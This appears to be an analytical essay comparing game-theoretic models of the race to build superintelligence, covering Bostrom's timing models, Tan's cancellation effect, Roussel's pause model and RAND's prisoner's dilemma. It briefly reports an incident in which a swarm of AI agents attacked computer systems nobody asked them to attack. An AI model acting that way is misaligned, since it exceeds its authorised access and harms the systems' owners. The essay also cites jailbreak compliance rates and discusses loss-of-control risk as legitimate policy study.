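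Bostrom also allows for safety research to speed up once researchers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because they could test it and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, such a system is five years away, and its arrival lets safety work proceed at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, before becoming very slow. If the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to pause for about nine months after the system arrives. If the decision-maker can also accelerate development, it is better to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But it depends on his assumption that safety work will speed up once the system arrives, and a developer who rushes ahead and then finds the pause impossible would face the danger without the safety progress the pause was meant to allow.

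Better medicine would make waiting more attractive. In the same scenario but with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if people's death rate fell to 0.07% before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom thinks such an early drop is unlikely because treatments need long trials and time to spread. Still, if less dangerous AI could provide many of the same cures, longer lives would be a much weaker reason to risk extinction.

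### Häggström's objections

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, considers Bostrom's argument reckless. His first complaint is that it leaves out future people, whose interests were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom had answered this kind of objection in his replies to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that a view that counts only existing people was worth studying separately because it could be one part of a more plausible view, but that he was not endorsing it.

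A little concern for future generations changes the timing model's results considerably. One reader recalculated them on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months, which best served existing people's own interests, to 11 years. Their life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

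Häggström also objects that Bostrom reduces what people want to their own well-being. He suspects that, if asked, most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and the evidence on what people care about is mixed. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because older people who want to protect their grandchildren would favour delay while younger people who want to save their grandparents would favour speed. This argument does not address the wish that humanity should continue.

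Häggström's most serious objection concerns consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. When a different critic complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that analysing a choice does not settle who should make it. He is right, but his own results make that question hard to avoid. He finds that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, so no single date can suit everyone. A surgeon operates on one patient, who can refuse, but a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who would rather wait.

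Finally, Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when someone challenges it. Bostrom says clearly that he is examining only one perspective, but he also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence. A policymaker who remembered only the comparison would draw a much stronger conclusion than the models support.

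Bostrom's simplest model and Jones's models share a related problem. They treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk. A reader objected that Bostrom's simplest model would also approve of killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years of life. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the outcomes would be extremely unequal. Both points are sound, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out.

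### Later AI instead of no AI

Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's 97% figure compare AI now with no AI. A settlement might only delay AI, and the acceptable risk is then much smaller. If a settlement postponed AI for ten years, after which it carried no risk of catastrophe, the highest risk worth taking to avoid the delay would be about 6% in Jones's second model (with γ = 2, 10% growth and half the death rate), compared with 29% when the alternative is no AI. In Bostrom's simplest model, it would be about 21% instead of 97%, or about 7% with the actual death rate. A 15% risk of catastrophe would be too high in Jones's model, and also in Bostrom's if it used the actual death rate. A settlement that left some risk in place would be less attractive.

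Both models also assume a single decision-maker who acts for everyone and has no rival. They therefore leave out safe loss and count every benefit of AI as a benefit of launching it. In a race, a state that held back might still receive cures developed by its rival. Longer lives are a reason to want superintelligence, but they are a reason to build it first only if the rival would finish much later or refuse to share the benefits. A rival also makes Bostrom's pause harder to carry out. His models often recommend waiting more than a year, but he estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors.

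## The view that a shared catastrophe does not deter racers who fear coming second

Jones's planner can stop using a dangerous AI once the risk outweighs the benefit. A state in a race may not have that choice, because its rival can continue even if the state stops. People who favour racing usually claim that the rival's victory would be intolerable and that the rival will race whatever anyone else does. If both claims are true, holding back leaves the danger in place and gives up the chance of winning.

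### The case for racing

President Trump gave a short version of the case in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. When a reporter in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). In a January memorandum, the Department of War (2026) had told American commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not who builds superintelligence, but the department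 weighed speed against safety in the same way.

Investors and technologists have argued along these lines for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Many of the people it quotes profit from the race, including Aschenbrenner, who later started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make the claims false.

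Trump said critics were warning of things that "won't happen". Other advocates believe that a catastrophe could happen and still think their side must stay ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must lead because AI could free authoritarian governments from their dependence on human enforcers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow down but rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

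Companies reason about each other in the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. The previous version committed the company to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the new version, Anthropic (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

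### How the catastrophe drops out

Tan turned this reasoning into a formal model, which he first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. Two risk-neutral states are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can perform every intellectual task that people can. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

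- V is the value of the prize, an AGI that stays under control.
- π (pi) is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each state.
- I is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower.

The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The follower did not deploy the AI, but it suffers just as much if the AI escapes control. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, therefore appears in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of leading:

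(1 − 2S)πV − I.

D has disappeared. However terrible the catastrophe, it does not affect which of the two positions is better. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Setting the advantage to zero gives the pre-emption threshold, the value of the prize at which a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so:

V_P* = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

A state might also ask whether deploying is worth anything at all. Setting the leader's own payoff to zero gives what Tan calls the survival threshold:

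V_S* = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

This threshold does rise with D. When the prize lies between the two thresholds, a state expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the prize is 10, a catastrophe costs 100, deploying costs 1 and the follower gets none of the prize. Leading is then worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and following is worth −20. Both states race, although both expect a net loss. The table shows what happens when only the cost of catastrophe changes.

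| Cost of catastrophe | Leading | Following | Pre-emption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −2 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 | −13 | −20 | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 1,000 | −193 | −200 | 1.25 | 251.25 |

Leading is better by 7 in every row. The width of the suicide region is V_S* − V_P*, which grows from 2.5 to 250 as the catastrophe gets worse. (Tan's paper mistakenly prints this difference as V_P* − V_S*, which would shrink.) A worse catastrophe turns races that would have been profitable into races that both sides should regret, without making either state more eager to deploy.

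Only the harm from a catastrophe cancels out completely. Its probability still matters a little, because a leader that loses control of its AI doesn't collect the prize. But with these numbers, leading is better than following as long as the AI has more than a 10% chance of being safe, so the states would race even with an 89% chance of catastrophe.

If neither state deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −13 or −20. Tan calculates that a planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice and wait to deploy until the prize was worth 51.25. Even that threshold is too low for anyone who cares about the rest of the world, because the model leaves out other countries' losses.

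A penalty that fell only on the leader would not cancel out. Tan suggests making each developer deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the deposit should be twice the loss from a catastrophe, or 200 in the example, and admits that nobody could afford it. His formula sets the deposit higher than necessary because it counts the money as lost only if a catastrophe follows, whereas under his proposal the developer would lose it either way. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40 would be enough to match the planner's threshold, and anything above 7 would make leading worse than following. Enforcement is the harder problem, since no regulator has authority over both the United States and China.

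### Racers who think they are safer

So far both states have been equally careful. If one believes that its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, and the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading becomes

π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It makes the risk of catastrophe affect the decision again, but now as a reason to race. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. Its expected loss from following is now 30 instead of 20, and the advantage of leading rises from 7 to 17. This state would race even for a worthless prize, because it would expect to lose 21 by leading and 30 by following. A greater fear of catastrophe would make it more eager to lead.

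Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as having justified building AI this way. *2028* offers some evidence for the belief. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests made using a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that the Chinese model was easier to misuse, but much weaker evidence about whether its makers would lose control of a superintelligence, which is what π measures.

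Both sides can also hold the belief, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Even the more careful state may raise the risk by racing if the pressure makes both sides cut corners. Anthropic accepts that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures. To avoid this, it favors a larger American lead, of 12 to 24 months. That might give American developers time to be careful, but it could also give China a reason to take more risks to catch up.

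The model leads Tan to doubt that a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of catastrophe, would stop the race. People might conclude that D is larger than they had thought, but D cancels, and a larger D makes racers who trust only themselves go faster. The events of 2026 were a small test of Tan's prediction, which has held up fairly well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow down because of AI's growing role in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident clearly changed some minds, and the United States and China have since agreed to talks and a hotline for reporting incidents. But Amodei still made a full pause conditional on China, and Trump still wanted to stay ahead.

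### Why risk aversion does not help

One might expect more cautious states than Tan's to hold back. They wouldn't. For any utility function u,

leading = π × u(winning) + (1 − π) × u(catastrophe)

following = π × u(safe loss) + (1 − π) × u(catastrophe).

The difference is π × [u(winning) − u(safe loss)], which is positive whenever winning is better than losing. The catastrophe term cancels out, however steeply utility falls near zero. This requires only that ruin be equally bad for both states, so that having paid the cost of deploying makes no difference to a state that has lost everything.

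A risk-averse agent preferred the sure half to the bet for everything because the sure half was safe. A state in Tan's race has no safe option. Both of its options are gambles with the same worst outcome and the same chance of reaching it. A safety-first rule doesn't help either. The options tie on the probability of disaster, so the state decides on their other merits and races.

If anything, risk aversion makes the race harder to stop, because a risk-averse state cares far more than a risk-neutral one about how little the loser keeps. A state that dreads subordination has a strong reason to race, and greater fear of catastrophe will not offset that reason as long as the state thinks catastrophe is equally likely whether or not it races.

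### When holding back changes the odds

Tan's whole argument depends on that last condition. Chinese experts interviewed by the state-run *Global Times* also start from the observation that the winner of a race can't escape AI's dangers, but they conclude that the major powers should cooperate (Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Tan reaches his bleaker conclusion because he gives the leader and the follower the same π, so a state that holds back in his model has no effect on the danger.

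In the example, leading brings a 20% chance of catastrophe and is worth −13. For a racer that gets nothing from a safe AI if it comes second, following is worth −100 times the chance of catastrophe. Following is therefore better if holding back lowers that chance below 13%, which means raising the rival's chance of deploying safely from 80% to more than 87%. The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal. If the catastrophe is valued at −100, holding back has to cut the risk by more than 7 percentage points. At −1,000 the threshold falls to 0.7 points, and at −10,000 to 0.07. For a large enough catastrophe, practically any reduction in risk justifies losing the race.

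The same arithmetic produces the saviour premium when holding back would raise the risk. So how bad the catastrophe would be is irrelevant to the decision only if restraint doesn't change its probability. Otherwise, the worse the catastrophe, the more the decision depends on whether restraint makes it more or less likely.

Tan's own assumptions suggest that restraint could make it less likely. He lets the chance of safe deployment rise with the time τ (tau) that developers spend on safety research:

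π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ (lambda) is the speed at which they learn. Under this formula, a developer that has reached 80% needs only about 27% more research time to reach 87%. If the first 80% took two years, the rest would take a little over six months. Amodei is similarly hopeful about extra time. He thinks that another year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

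A rival has to want to use the extra time, and Tan gives a reason why it might. If a state can verify that nobody else is close to deploying, it no longer fears being overtaken and can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. In the example, it would wait until the prize reached 26.25 instead of deploying at 1.25. A laggard could give its rival that security by visibly dropping out. The laggard would still be trusting its rival to use the time well and to treat it decently afterwards.

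Holding back could also mean that nobody deploys. Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive because the threat of retaliation also restrains its enemy. His formula for how valuable a first strike would have to be is the same as the survival threshold with S set to zero. Mathematically, the two cases differ only in the result of waiting, which preserves the peace in the nuclear case but leaves the rival to go ahead in the AI case.

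Suppose instead that the rival might deploy, and that both states get zero if it doesn't. In the example, holding back is better unless the rival is more than 65% likely to deploy. If the catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, a state should race only if it is more than 96.5% sure that its rival will deploy anyway.

Cancellation is most plausible at the end of a race, when both states have a finished system and one is about to switch it on. By then, holding back for a week would hardly change the danger. Tan models this moment, and he accepts that restraint can be stable in models where both sides choose before the race begins. But most of the decisions governments and companies face in 2026, about chips, training runs and safety tests, come earlier and can still affect how dangerous the last step will be.

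### Would the rival race anyway?

The advocates' argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that China will race regardless, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. On 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI because of "one concern or another" (Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). This shows that at least one influential adviser opposes slowing down, but not how Beijing would respond if the United States offered to stop too. China had little reason to welcome what Amodei proposed in September. He wanted the United States to slow only as far as it could without letting China catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), and to keep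 the export controls on advanced chips.

Transformer argues that China has not been racing for superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for the technology, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards AGI, and it has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious national attempt would require. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive and writer, calls the idea that China would press on if America slowed down "complete BS". Still, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI, and a government can change its plans before it publishes the change.

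Acting on the claim may also make it true. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese one it was meant to beat, much as the Manhattan Project spurred the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. He also questions whether a victory would be complete, since the United States could not impose its will on Vietnam or Afghanistan despite being far stronger than its opponents there. If a lead in AI gave less than total control, the follower would keep more and have less to fear from losing. In the example, though, the incentive to race disappears only when the follower gets about 44% of the prize, a large share for the losing side.

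A state that doesn't know its rival's intentions could try to find out before it races. The verifiable freeze that Amodei asks for would let it do so, and in Tan's model verification calms the race while both sides are still far from AGI. Near the end, verification could intensify the race, because a laggard that can see its rival about to win may launch an unsafe AI in self-defence. Tan would therefore combine verification with a promise that the loser gets a share of the prize.

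## The view that a shared catastrophe gives each side a selfish reason to hold back

Tan's result holds only if the danger stays the same when a state holds back. Several researchers argue that restraint can reduce the danger, and that this can outweigh the fear of coming second even for a purely selfish state. Katja Grace wrote in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

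### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

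A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. To overtake the leader, the weaker team must cut its safety below the leader's by slightly more than the gap in capability. It stops trying when the extra danger cancels out the benefit of winning, which happens when

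leader's safety = capability lead / enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the teams consider a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, the chance falls to 60%. If they consider it a fifth as bad, the leader can be completely safe.

Knowing more about each other can make the teams more reckless. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% if both teams know each other's capability and their own, but 50% if neither team knows even its own. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 42% and 0%.

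### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a simpler choice between racing and pausing. A state's expected payoff in their model is

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

Here s is the state's own safety level and r is its rival's. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 and a state that races has 0.85, so the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. As before, W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost of catastrophe.

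The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ (delta), and on σ (sigma), which the paper describes as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in the formulas one of the states always builds it, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

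If two rivals are equal, and one that races while the other pauses wins 80% of the time, σ is about 0.11. If the loser also gets nothing (W = 1), a state's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| State races | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If its rival pauses, the state should pause too if C is above 1.5, but if its rival races, the state should pause only if C is above 7.5. The second threshold is much higher because pausing alone reduces the risk only slightly. The rival still wins 80% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%. When the rival also pauses, the state's pause lowers the chance from 12% to zero.

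Restraint is easier when losing the race is less bad. If the loser keeps half the value of winning (W = 0.5), the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 3.25.

A larger role for luck has a similar effect. With W = 1, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from about 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. If luck plays no part, a racer always beats an equally capable state that pauses. Pausing alone then leaves the danger at 15%, so no catastrophe is bad enough to justify it, which matches Tan's result. Even then, a state should pause if its rival is pausing and C is above about 2.3.

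### Comparing a safe loss with a catastrophe

C measures how much worse catastrophe is than total subordination, because zero on this scale is the payoff of a state that has lost everything to a safe rival. At C = 1.5, the drop from subordination to catastrophe is one and a half times the drop from victory to subordination.

Enmity expresses the same preferences in one number. It compares how much a state would lose if its rival won with how much it would lose in a catastrophe, measuring both from victory:

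enmity = W / (1 + C).

In the example, a state should pause if its enmity is below 0.4 when its rival pauses, or below about 0.12 when its rival races. These two limits produce all four thresholds for W = 1 and W = 0.5. When W is 1, an enmity below 0.5 already represents the same preferences as a catastrophe cost above 1, which Roussel and colleagues present as an advance on the older model. The new results come from the other changes, chiefly the all-or-nothing choice and the role of luck.

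This also shows how sharing the prize could help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the older model with a pledge that the winning company will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the companies have an enmity of 0.6, the winner donates half its profits, and both companies value the donations slightly less than their own profits, at a point 20% of the way down from those profits to a disaster. Their effective enmity then falls to 0.33. In the example, that makes them willing to pause if their rival also pauses, provided they trust the winner to pay.

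### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues describe four strategic "worlds", each with a different set of stable outcomes. An outcome is stable if neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. The table shows when each world arises with W = 1, first for equal rivals and then for a leader who would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice.

| World | Stable outcome | Equal rivals | Clear leader |
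|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.5 | C below 2.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | C from 1.5 to 7.5 | Never |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | C from 2.4 to 3 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | C above 7.5 | C above 3 |

A clear lead makes the laggard more tempted to race but the leader more willing to pause. Racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 50%. The leader has a good chance of winning even if it pauses, so once C is above 2.4 it is willing to pause without any assurance that the laggard will too. If C is above 3, the laggard then has no reason to race either. Equal rivals with the same fear of catastrophe could still race because neither trusts the other.

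### A pause that still has a loser

Under a mutual pause in this model, one state still builds superintelligence first, but does so safely. If W is 1, the other state gets nothing, so equal rivals each have an even chance of getting everything or nothing. A risk-averse state would find that much less attractive than a settlement that guaranteed it half.

If the winner takes 90% of all resources and the loser keeps 10%, a state with log utility values a guaranteed half at 0.73, on a scale where losing is 0 and winning is 1. In the example, it values racing against a rival that keeps the agreement at 0.68 at most, even if catastrophe is no worse than losing. A settlement that reliably gave a risk-averse state half of all resources could therefore keep it from racing, even if it would race against a rival that only paused.

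A philosophy teacher considers an agreement not to build superintelligence at all in a forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026). If neither side builds it, nothing changes. If one side breaks the agreement, it either wins or causes a catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is then better if

risk of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > chance of safe victory × gain from victory.

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

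This condition does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because nobody loses while both sides comply. That harm matters only when a state doubts that its rival will comply. The post quotes a critic, Hunter Ash, who thinks such doubts are decisive. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them unused to deter an attack. But if building a superintelligence is the same as using it, a state that discovers a secret project too late has nothing to retaliate with.

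### How much trust a pause needs

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, show how the problem changes as the shared danger grows. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. Acceleration is the better choice against a cautious rival if

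(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they face a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to. For example, if the first country gets 1, the second gets nothing and x is 20%, the dividing line between the two games is an expected cost of 0.3.

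Unlike Roussel and colleagues, the RAND researchers count the harm from a catastrophe whenever anyone accelerates, even if the cautious country wins. A country with an accelerating rival therefore faces the same harm whether or not it holds back, as in Tan's model, so no catastrophe is bad enough to justify restraint. Mutual restraint can be stable in both the RAND and Roussel models, but only in Roussel's can it make sense for a country to hold back alone.

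The RAND researchers also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely in any one round and restraint brings good returns in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This threat works best when AGI still seems far away, because near the end of the race a country that cheats may win before its rival can punish it.

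In Roussel and colleagues' model, when rivals are equal and W = 1, a state needs to be 73% confident that its rival will pause before it will pause too if C is 2, 43% if C is 3 and 15% if C is 5. Halving the winner's advantage at C = 2 also lowers the required confidence to 15%. A treaty with imperfect inspections could therefore work if both sides feared catastrophe enough, or feared each other's victory less.

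Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the same point about inspections in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, mainly because it would need enormous data centres, so inspectors could check for one without learning many military secrets. This seems optimistic, because companies can train commercial models in the same data centres. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient or more widely distributed training would make inspections harder.

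### Turning the case for racing against itself

In their main argument, Katzke and Futerman accept what advocates of racing already believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival with nuclear weapons would have good reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would be catastrophic, since it could defeat any army. Loss of control would also be more likely, because such an advantage probably requires AI to improve too quickly for safety research to keep up. Even a controlled superintelligence could let the few people in charge of it overthrow their own government, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

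This is a strong reply to anyone who expects complete military dominance but treats the dangers of racing as minor, but it does not settle what a frightened state should do. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. If a Chinese victory is as bad as a catastrophe, the United States races.

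The conclusion depends on that last assumption. If a Chinese project also had a 10% chance of going out of control, holding back would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and an 18% risk of subordination. A state that cared only about avoiding these two outcomes should hold back if it considered catastrophe more than 2.25 times as bad as subordination.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also begins with the advocates' view and then changes the payoffs step by step. Its numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

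| State's payoff | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that victory brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the dangers makes a mutual race worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone remains the best outcome for each state. This seems to overrate racing alone, since a state that does so may also cut corners. The dilemma disappears if racing alone is worth less to each state than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would bring dominance, because spies could steal the leading model and a desperate rival could attack the data centres. A state that lost control of its AI while rushing ahead would also fail to gain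 dominance.

In every row, a state still does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival certain to race, partly because extinction might be much worse than the rival's dominance. They think such certainty is unrealistic and that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

### Whose estimate of the catastrophe counts

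The thresholds depend on utilities that nobody has measured. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that victory might be as good as catastrophe would be bad, especially for a leader who hoped that superintelligence would let them live for centuries. If the gain and loss were equal, that leader would keep an agreement not to build only when the risk of catastrophe exceeded 50%.

The thresholds also depend on how leaders perceive the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is shifting in favour of restraint. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since. This is good evidence that officials take the danger more seriously than they once did, but weak evidence that they consider it worse than losing to a rival, because a government can pay for safety research and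 still race. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

Amodei and Musk both run companies that develop frontier AI, even though they have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, according to the forum post. They may value victory more than survival, but racing is also stable in a coordination game when everyone expects everyone else to race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

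If two states disagree about the danger, the less worried one can start a race that the other then joins. Suppose two equal rivals have W = 1, and one puts C at 5 while the other puts it at 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would have joined a mutual pause, but its C is below 7.5, so it races too. Persuading only the more worried state that catastrophe is even worse would at best lead it to pause alone, because a mutual pause requires the less worried state to change its mind.

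The results depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk. In the example with equal rivals and W = 1, lowering the risk to 5% while keeping the 80% chance of winning raises the threshold for joining a mutual pause from 1.5 to 6.5. At a risk of 1%, the threshold is 36.5. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much racing adds to the risk.

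## How much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe and who bears the loss

Roussel and colleagues assume no risk of catastrophe if the winner paused, so all the danger in their model comes from racing. But a superintelligence that nobody rushed to build could still escape human control. A party that held back would still face that danger, so only the risk that racing adds is a reason for restraint.

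The case for settling is much weaker if a settlement leaves some risk of catastrophe. In the earlier example with log utility, a party certain to beat its rival preferred a risk-free half of all resources to racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe if catastrophe was worse than keeping 1% of all resources. If the settlement carries a 10% risk, because the parties would still build superintelligence eventually, the party should settle only if catastrophe is worse than keeping about four millionths of all resources.

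Racing could also add to the danger in ways other than rewarding developers who cut corners. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and officials who dread losing the race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. These mechanisms are plausible, but we can't tell from them alone how much risk racing adds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the added risk for an illustrative case.

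### How speed and safety research interact

Gan follows competing labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Its hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

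F is the capability of the lab's AI, and speed is how fast F is rising. The term h(F) is the danger of simply having an AI of that capability, and this danger accumulates month by month. The term k(F) × speed is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%.

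A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger from the AI it already has. In Gan's main case, if safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add to the danger.

Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab has to cut its capability research drastically to slow down much. Halving the share of computing power that goes to this research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22.

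### Why each lab counts only part of the hazard

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. A lab that speeds up endangers all of them but considers only its own loss, which is a third of the total if there are three equal labs. It keeps the full benefit of finishing sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize at its rivals' expense.

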